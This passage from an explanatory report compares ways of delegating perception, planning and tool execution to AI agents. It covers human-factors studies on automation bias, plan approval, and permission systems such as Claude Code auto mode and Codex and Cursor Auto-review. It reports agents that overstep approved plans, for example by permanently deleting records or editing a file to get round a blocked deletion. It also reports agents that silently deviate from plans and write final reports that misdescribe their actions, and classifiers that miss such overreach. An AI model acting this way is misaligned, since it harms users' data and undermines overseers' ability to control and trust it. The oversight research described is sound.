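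The autopilot gave the best results on the earlier trials but the worst on the seventh. The line alone had also improved on steering by hand in the earlier trials, and it did participants little harm when it was wrong. This is the best single result in favour of delegating perception first. But the participants could compare the line with the camera views, whereas an employee who sees only the agent's summary of a complaint has nothing to compare it with.

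Wickens describes a second experiment, in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes, and they coped with this first error much better than the rest. This suggests that seeing the underlying data can offset some of the harm even when the automation is already choosing actions. Wickens notes that the experiment did not test errors by an aid that only informs people, so a full comparison is still missing.

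The flight-simulation study *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) divided the work at a later point, with the computer finding and identifying the target and the pilot deciding whether to release a weapon. Pilots who made that decision responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. The result supports leaving the final decision to people, but faster responses don't show that pilots would notice when the computer has identified the wrong target.

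### The nuclear control-room dispute

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the hypothesis holds for skilled people doing complicated work. They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. During the work, a valve failed to close. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of the failure or change their workload, and their situation awareness rose, although the hypothesis predicted it would fall.

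The meta-analysis itself gave some support to the doubt. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out its four studies whose participants were not students. None of the four showed a loss of situation awareness or worse performance after a breakdown, although not all of them measured both.

Wickens and colleagues replied to the nuclear study with five objections. The most important is that a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed, while the procedure system helping the crews kept working. The hypothesis concerns failures of the aid itself, and a working aid might well help people deal with broken equipment. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue that researchers have sometimes defined automation failure too narrowly. Even under a broad definition, though, a support agent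 that correctly reports a payment system's outage is in a different position from one that misreads a complaint, and the nuclear study resembles the first case.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators rated how important various process parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had anticipated criticism of this questionnaire and answered that it had worked well in another experiment. That supports its use in general, but it doesn't show that the crews were following the plant's current state, which they would need to do to take over.

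The next objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the crews' opinions. As automation increased, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems, as the hypothesis predicts, and rated their cooperation with the automation less favourably. The researchers discounted the ratings because performance had not changed. Both readings are reasonable, because people may sense a danger that a few scenarios are too short to expose, or they may simply dislike an unfamiliar system.

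Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning later answered this objection by adding data from two more scenarios, which made the test considerably more sensitive. They still found no effect on response time or task performance.

The last objection was that the study had not measured routine performance, so it could not test whether a gain in normal conditions comes with a loss after failure. An earlier experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed measured both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

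The dispute makes the meta-analysis a weaker guide to expert work. But the control-room evidence gives little support to the opposite view, that skilled people can safely leave decisions to an agent, because the crews always had a working aid. It also cannot show whether an employee would notice that an agent had misread something, since the fault was in the equipment and the crews had their own instruments.

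### Losing the skill needed to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can erode the skills people need when it fails. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over in difficult conditions. But skills fade without practice, so an operator who has done little by hand for months must suddenly deal with a harder case than the ones the machine handled. Wickens gives the examples of a pilot's skill at flying by hand and a calculator user's memory of long division.

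This weakens the claim that people who still choose the action stay able to take over from an agent. An employee who decides on refunds from the agent's summaries keeps practising those decisions, but she does not practise reading a long, angry message and working out what the customer wants. She needs both skills if the agent goes offline.

Recent experiments with AI assistants give Bainbridge's argument some support, though over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved twelve fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these,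 compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped more.

The first trial may have exaggerated the gap, because its rules for excluding weak participants could not detect people who had got their answers from the assistant. In a second trial, which screened everyone beforehand, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

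Liu and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the assistant. Those who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. A hint leaves the person to finish the problem, much as an informing agent leaves an employee to choose the action. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, even though they had done about equally well on the initial test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

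The trials with fractions show that worse performance without the assistant can appear well before anyone would think of it as a lost skill. This is a reason to have employees handle some messages from start to finish without the agent. The trials lasted about a quarter of an hour and concerned a school subject, so they cannot show how quickly an experienced employee loses a skill built up over ten years.

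### When an assistant supplies evidence and when it supplies a verdict

People also tend to accept an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this bias leads people to overlook problems the system has not flagged and to act on wrong advice. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

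In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help provoke this. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. A second AI system had researched each sentence on the web, and the researchers varied how much of its work people saw. They focused on 280 sentences about which the second system was unsure. It judged 60% of them correctly, while people without help judged 69% correctly.

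Showing people only search results and verbatim quotations from web pages raised their accuracy to 73%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, and was no worse than without help where the verdict was wrong.

When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

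These results suggest that the danger starts at an earlier stage than the meta-analysis indicates. A verdict that a sentence is false is an interpretation rather than a recommended action, so it belongs to perception. For the support agent, the evidence would be two customer records with the matching lines quoted, and the verdict would be "these are the same customer." If the finding carries over, an owner who delegates all of perception has already passed the point where people start to defer. A safer first step would be to delegate the search and leave the conclusion to an employee.

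However, the 280 sentences were ones the assistant found hard, and verdicts from a more reliable assistant would mislead people less often. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants after they had gained practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than unaided people.

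*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions with partly similar results. Participants who saw wrong AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than those who saw none, and written reasoning made them rely on the suggestions more. Highlighting the relevant passages did not make this worse, but wrong suggestions still misled participants who saw the highlighting.

An AI can also hold back a verdict by offering alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that a model rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. They used questions on which the model's confidence was low, drawn from tests of knowledge, reading and deception detection. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

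About two-thirds of that gain came from people adopting the model's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. So the alternatives did not mislead people, but they did little to help them catch the model's mistakes, which is a supervisor's job. People also had few chances to correct the model. Xu and colleagues found that, on the full set of questions, the model was wrong while unaided people were right only 8.9% of the time.

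These experiments all tested single judgements, not an agent working through a long task under supervision. The participants also knew that their job was to check the AI. An employee with many other tasks would probably check less.

### The costs of delegated reading

An agent that reads on someone's behalf also chooses what that person sees. Suppose a mother and daughter share a surname and a phone number, and an AI support agent concludes that their two records belong to one customer. It asks an employee for permission to move the older record to the trash as a duplicate. The request would make sense if the records were duplicates, so the employee approves it. She has checked the plan only against the agent's account of the facts, and she would have had to open both records to find out that the account was wrong.

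The company could improve this approval prompt by showing the two records side by side, with the differing birth dates visible. Jain and colleagues' findings suggest that exact quotations would help her more than the agent's explanation of why the records match. Having ordinary software copy the quotations from the database would also help, because a language model can misquote a record as easily as misread it.

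A better approval prompt doesn't help with messages that the agent has filtered out. If the agent files a complaint as a newsletter and proposes no action, no prompt appears, so an employee who reviews every proposed action will still miss the complaint. The mistake then goes unnoticed until the customer writes again or gives up.

Random checks can shorten that time. Suppose the agent files 1,000 messages a month as newsletters, and ten of them are really complaints. An employee who rereads 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, has about a 65% chance of finding at least one complaint. She would then know to look for others. The check takes back perhaps an hour of the time delegation was supposed to save, and an owner who counts only approved actions will see no reason for it.

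An agent can also read information that its task does not require. Files and messages may contain passwords, access keys or a colleague's medical details, and an agent can use or repeat whatever it has read. In the PocketOS incident, for example, an agent came across a credential. Text from outside may also contain hostile instructions, which an agent can mistake for its owner's.

Read access therefore needs limits of its own. The support agent needs to read the inbox and the customer database, but not the folder where an employee once saved the database password. The company can block access to that folder without losing any convenience.

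## Delegating planning

After the support agent reads the messages, it proposes a plan for handling them, commits to it, and may revise it along the way. A bad proposal is easy to take back. Suppose the agent finds 300 pairs of records that share a phone number and proposes to merge each pair, move the older record to the trash, and email the customer. An employee who dislikes the plan can close the window without changing the database.

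A commitment becomes harder to reverse as the work proceeds. If the employee changes her mind before the first merge, there is nothing to undo. After 60 pairs have been merged, she can still restore 60 records from the trash, but 60 customers have already received an email about a change that no longer applies. Adopting the plan was reversible, yet it led to 60 emails that can't be taken back, without any further human decision.

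An agent can make a reversible plan irreversible by revising it. Partway through the list, the database blocks a merge of two records because one has an open invoice. To finish the merge anyway, the agent copies the customer's details into a new record and permanently deletes both old ones. The employee had agreed to a plan that used only the trash, not to permanent deletion, and she may never learn of the change.

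### Approving the plan or checking the actions

One view is that people should approve the plan and the agent should carry it out, because a plan is short, readable and determines many later steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system built on this idea, which starts work only when the user accepts the plan. The paper's main argument is that an agent may work for hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less effort than doing so afterwards. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. An agent looking for a Surface laptop charger might sensibly plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it can change that step.

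Experienced developers gave similar reasons in interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They drafted plans with their agents and split large tasks into small ones so that they would have less to review and fix later. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then make a conflicting one hours later.

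The opposite position is to delegate planning early and check actions instead, because a plan alone changes nothing. The agent can change plans freely, provided that a person or software examines each consequential tool call before it runs.

The two positions make different assumptions about where errors arise and where people catch them. Plan approval works if the serious errors lie in the goal or the method and a reader can see them in the text. If they lie in the details, or at least become visible there, checking actions works. For example, the support agent might plan to merge all customer records that share a phone number. A reviewer could see this faulty method in one line of the plan but miss it in 300 separate merge requests, each of which might look reasonable. Checking actions could catch the agent entering record 4471 instead of 4417, a detail that no plan would contain.

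Short plans leave a lot open, while lists of actions are tedious to check. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a common failure was a plan at the wrong level of detail, which the agent carrying it out had to interpret. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), as summarised by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), reports three user studies that found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to verify. An interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

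### What users of a coding agent decide

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly behave as the first position recommends. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

To get these figures, Anthropic had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session. The model classified decisions about the goal, the general approach or how to tell when the work was finished as planning, and decisions about details such as which files, code or commands to use as execution. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. If a user made three of four planning decisions and one of ten execution decisions, the user's share would be 75% for planning and 10% for execution.

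This method doesn't separate proposing a plan from committing to it. When Claude writes a plan and the user types "yes", the classifier must credit one of them, though both contributed. The figures also don't show what Claude could do without permission, since it may choose a command and still need approval to run it. Anthropic adds that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check on the classifier. The study excludes sessions that run without a user taking part, which make up a substantial share of use.

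Claude did more work without supervision when users delegated planning. It took about 16 actions per instruction when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Users may have delegated more planning on tasks that needed more steps, so the figures do not show that delegation caused the difference. Either way, a user who hands over planning will typically have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

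Another comparison seems to favour plan approval more directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic was announcing an automated check to replace most of those requests, and cited the gap as evidence that people approve them out of habit.

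But a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, wants more detail or has just remembered a requirement, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well users catch errors. Suppose 10 of 100 plans contain a serious flaw, and users reject 39 for reasons unrelated to the flaws. They will stop about four of the flawed plans and approve the other six. If 20 of 1,000 permission requests are dangerous and users reject 30, including all 20 dangerous ones, they catch every dangerous request with a rejection rate of 3%.

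To compare the two checkpoints, researchers would have to plant known errors in both. Anthropic planted them in permission requests, and testers missed most of them, but it reported no equivalent test for plans. The 39% still shows that people often have something to say about a plan. They may have less to say about permission requests, since most are for routine commands.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives another reason not to treat activity as a sign of effective oversight. Its 36 participants tested an agent's code and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

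### Experiments on approving and editing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human involvement in planning and execution separately. An agent wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were correct. The researchers assigned 248 participants to four conditions, in which they could edit the plan, check each action, do both or do neither. Checking meant approving the agent's next action, giving feedback or specifying a different action.

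The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Return flight | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
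| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Letting participants edit the agent's plan significantly improved results on the currency task and worsened them on the alarm task. The currency plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless somebody split the step. Few participants managed to fix this. The alarm plan was already correct, and participants' changes made it worse. On all three tasks with correct plans, editing lowered the average quality of the plan.

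Checking the agent's actions significantly increased correct results only on the task of planning a trip to Japan. The plan there was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and some participants corrected the choice. He et al. conclude that user involvement brings more consistent benefits in execution than in planning. That conclusion relies heavily on this one task, where more than three-quarters of attempts still failed when participants checked the actions.

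Participants were also bad at recognising flawed plans. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% said they trusted each of the three flawed ones to produce a correct outcome. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a flawed plan could still succeed. The credit card plan, for example, worked in 78% of attempts with no human involvement. The currency plan is a fairer test because it could not succeed as written, and at least 80% of these participants trusted it. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look reliable.

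Even when the plan had the top quality rating, 235 of 717 attempts went wrong. In almost all of those 235, the agent either supplied a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so these errors are probably rarer now. There is less reason to expect that people have become better at spotting flaws in a well-written plan.

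People are also poor at choosing between plans. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed 126 people two AI-written plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. Participants picked the plan they expected to help more, then followed one of the two at random. The plan most people preferred led to faster and more accurate answers than the other 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. Their preferences were no better at predicting which plan would help an agent based on GPT-4o, at 55% in maths and 49% in trivia.

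Some flaws appeared only when somebody tried the plan. One trivia plan told users to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated in a single search. This looked efficient, but the search tool led one user to an irrelevant page, while a plan with two smaller searches worked. Most of the plans in the study were usable, so the results don't show how well people recognise a dangerous one.

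People may steer better when they can change a plan after seeing some results. In *Cocoa* (2024), 16 researchers each did one task with an editable plan and another by chatting with the same underlying agent. They rated the version with the plan easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat) but no more useful. They edited 28 of 86 steps, and several changed a plan after seeing what an earlier step had produced. The steering ratings measure how much control people felt they had, and the study did not measure how many errors they caught.

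The experiments support parts of both positions. A bad plan can make success impossible, as supporters of plan approval assume, and many errors arise in execution, as supporters of the other position assume. But people often miss both the flaws in a plan and the errors in its execution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which the choice of oversight strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

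### When circumstances change midway

The main objection to plan approval is that it covers only the circumstances the person had in mind. In *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 failed ten out of ten runs when information changed without notice while it was working. It succeeded in all ten matching runs that added a review step displaying the current record again. A person could have read the plan perfectly before approving it and still not prevented the failures.

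Agents also depart from their plans without being told to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 2,646 real coding sessions in which the agent had stated a plan. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of their stated steps. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

Departures from a plan are therefore common and often harmless, at least in coding. A system that asked for approval each time would interrupt people for little benefit. But later changes to code are a narrow measure of harm, because they would not show, for example, that the agent had sent an email it shouldn't have.

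A person who approved the plan may not find out that the agent changed it. The further the agents departed from their plans, the more their final reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done (a correlation of about 0.55). The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. An employee should check the log of tool calls to see whether the support agent kept to the trash.

One way to address the objection is to approve a plan with stated limits. The employee could allow the agent to merge up to 300 pairs and use the trash, but forbid permanent deletion and email. The agent could then change its method within those limits without asking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes a developer who did something similar by listing things the agent must never delete.

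However, people may be reluctant to set firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant, which attempted seven actions beyond its assigned task. One group approved or refused each action, while another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

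The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided every time. The rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. The 16 "never" rules blocked everything they covered. The rules were general, and people might find it easier to set a firm limit for a plan they have just read. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

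The other reply is to require new approval when the agent deviates from the plan. *Magentic-UI* reviews progress after each round of work, and if it judges that the plan needs replacing, it asks the user to approve a new one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan beforehand and asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The timing of the request matters. The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) raises unresolved choices before dependent work begins, but reviews the agent's material adjustments only at the end of a response, when an email may already have been sent.

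*Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent adaptation" for an agent that changes course without revealing what changed or why. Their system displays each revision, keeps the finished work and lets the user correct only the remaining steps. With expert guidance, they repeated 26 tasks that the agent had failed alone. Of these, 17 succeeded completely and six partly, with about two interventions per task. But no comparison group had the agent try again by itself, so some of the improvement may have been luck. Correcting an agent midway can also be harder in ordinary use. One developer in the interviews said that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

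Renewed approval has a further weakness when the agent itself decides whether it has deviated, because it won't ask about a change it hasn't noticed. This makes silent changes like those in *EnvOS* dangerous. Stated limits avoid this problem if software enforces them. If the support agent's database account cannot delete records permanently, the locked invoice leads to a refused call and a question for the employee, whether or not the agent recognises that it has left the plan. Such a limit doesn't prevent mistakes that stay within it. The agent could merge a mother's record with her daughter's and move the older one to the trash while keeping to the approved plan.

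## Delegating tool execution through permission systems

The simplest permission systems block one type of tool call regardless of the agent's plan. A database account that cannot permanently delete records is an example. Many calls are harder to allow or block in advance. Sending an email is usually fine but occasionally disastrous, so an owner needs controls that can distinguish between emails. The table shows how the five main types of control apply to the support agent.

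| Control | What it does with a tool call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Holds the call until a person allows or refuses it | An employee reads each email before it goes out |
| Allow rule | Runs any call that matches a stored pattern | The agent may always add a tag to a customer's record |
| Sandbox | Runs the call in a confined space with limited access to files and the network | The agent tries out a merge on a copy of the database |
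| Automated reviewer | Has a second AI model allow or block the call | A model checks whether an employee asked for this email |
| Fixed prohibition | Always refuses the call | Permanent deletion fails, even if an employee asks for it |

Allow rules, sandboxes and prohibitions produce the same result every time, so an owner can work out beforehand what the agent will be able to do. But they can't detect whether an employee wanted a particular email sent. A person can judge that, and a language model can to some extent, though both make mistakes.

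Products therefore combine the controls, and the result depends on their order. If an allow rule lets every database command run, a reviewer placed after it never examines a deletion. Claude Code checks the user's prohibitions first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they apply even in the mode that skips nearly every other check.

### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Users who tired of this could set up a sandbox, which needed configuring for each new capability, or turn the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a "middle path" in which software, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. By December, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions.

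Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Suppose a developer at the small company asks the agent to find out why the newsletter goes out twice and fix it. Auto mode sorts the agent's tool calls as follows.

1. Tools that cannot change anything run at once, so the agent can search the code and read the mailing script. Calls that match the developer's own allow rules also run. The exception is any rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command, which auto mode sets aside.
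2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without review, so the agent can correct the script. Anthropic's reasoning is that the developer can inspect such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files and can restore them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the call. This covers shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. If the agent wants to run the mailing script to see whether the fix worked, which might email every customer, the classifier has to allow it.

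The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If a call is flagged, the classifier checks the same material again, reasoning step by step, and blocks the call only if this second check also flags it. Only a small share of calls therefore need the slower reasoning.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including irreversible destruction, weakening a system's security and skipping reviews on shared systems. The classifier also decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the job could have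 belonged to someone else.

The classifier bases these judgements on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also strips out tool outputs, since a file or web page may contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's explanations and tool results, but this made it worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the longer text gave the agent's framing more influence. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design has a gap too. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. Later versions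 supply a little more context, such as whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that would discard it.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. In the March version, an unattended session ended there because there was nobody to ask. According to the autumn documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

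### The order built into auto mode

Auto mode builds an order of delegation into software. Perception and planning come first, so the agent can update its to-do list or switch into planning without permission. Changes that a developer can reverse come next, followed by all other actions, which go ahead unless the classifier blocks them. A person decides only after repeated blocks or when someone has written a rule that requires a prompt.

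The order uses the kind of tool as a stand-in for reversibility. This works well for source code, but version control can restore only what somebody has saved to it. An edit can also have effects outside the project. Suppose a mailing program reads the list of newsletter subscribers from the project folder every night, and the agent adds 4,000 former customers to it by mistake. The developer can restore the list the next morning, but those people have already received the newsletter.

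Auto mode falls back to asking a person after a set number of blocked calls, regardless of what is at stake. It prompts the developer after blocking three harmless commands that look suspicious, but not after the classifier has let the agent permanently delete a table. Claude Code lists recent blocks for the user to review, but the most damaging mistakes will be among the calls the classifier allowed.

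### Automated review in Cursor and Codex

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both have a mode called Auto-review. The comparison below is based on Cursor's *Run Modes* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, calls that match narrow allow rules | Calls that match allow rules, and shell commands that work inside a sandbox | Everything the sandbox permits |
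| What the reviewer can consult | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The call, the current request and the user's instructions; it can also open files | Messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results; it can also run read-only checks |
| What follows a block | The agent looks for a safer way | The agent tries something else, or the user gets a prompt if it persists | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
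| What ends repeated blocks | A prompt after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | No stated limit | The run stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Codex first confines its agent to a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. An automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits, which a person would otherwise have to approve. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's access stays the same.

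The sandbox removes the need to review most actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Instead, an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked.

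The three companies give their reviewers different information. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results so that neither can mislead the classifier. Codex supplies both but withholds the agent's hidden reasoning. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that Cursor's reviewer can open files because whether a command to run a script is safe can depend on the script's contents. Anthropic's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, since the text appears in a tool call, but it does not receive the contents of a script that already existed.

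Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the calls it examines, and about 7% of conversations in Auto-review mode include at least one interruption. These figures measure how often Cursor interrupts its users, not how many harmful calls the reviewer lets through. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and OpenAI similarly warns that its reviewer offers no firm guarantee.

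### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested the March version of auto mode on real tool calls by its own employees. The classifier blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary calls (0.4%). It also allowed about nine of 52 overreaching actions (17%) that employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate of allowed overreach could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also be more likely to miss.

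The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, about 850 of the 10,000. Anthropic accepted missing more overreaching actions in order to block far fewer ordinary calls. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It might, for instance, count a request to tidy up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

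Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that their reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, so it missed about one in ten. Comparing this miss rate with Anthropic's does not show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI had to construct its dangerous cases while Anthropic collected real ones.

Auto mode did much worse when the user's wishes were unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete old code branches or stored files. They varied how vague each request was, how many targets it might cover and how serious a mistake would be. A fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

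Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't use the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them instead. This gap matters only where a project file controls something of value, as the subscriber list does. But the classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side.

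A reviewer may also fully understand the request but not know what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's auto mode on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could easily lead to harm, and harm occurred in 14.8% of them. In another 102 tasks, a tool that the user had asked for also destroyed a file, and harm occurred in 62.7%. The researchers used substitute models for both the agent and the classifier, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's shipped product. Codex would not necessarily have done better, because its reviewer considers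 only requests to leave the sandbox, and most of the harm in these tasks happened inside the agent's own workspace.

They propose running the command first and reviewing its effects afterwards. The system saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command inside a sandbox, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the copy. Replacing auto mode's classifier with this system, while keeping the same models, reduced harm to 10.0% on the larger set and 6.9% on the smaller.

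Wu and colleagues also paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Their reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless tasks without the report and 1% with it. In effect, the method turns an action that might be irreversible into a trial that the system can reverse. It cannot do this for an email or any other effect that leaves the sandbox, so the researchers cut off the network during the trial run.

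### Testing people on the same commands

People may miss even more, particularly when an agent keeps asking for approval. In what is called approval fatigue, someone stops reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic suspected this was happening because users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show fatigue, since OpenAI's automated reviewer doesn't tire and approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Approval rates, like the rejection rates for plans, also don't measure how well a reviewer catches errors.

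To measure that, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

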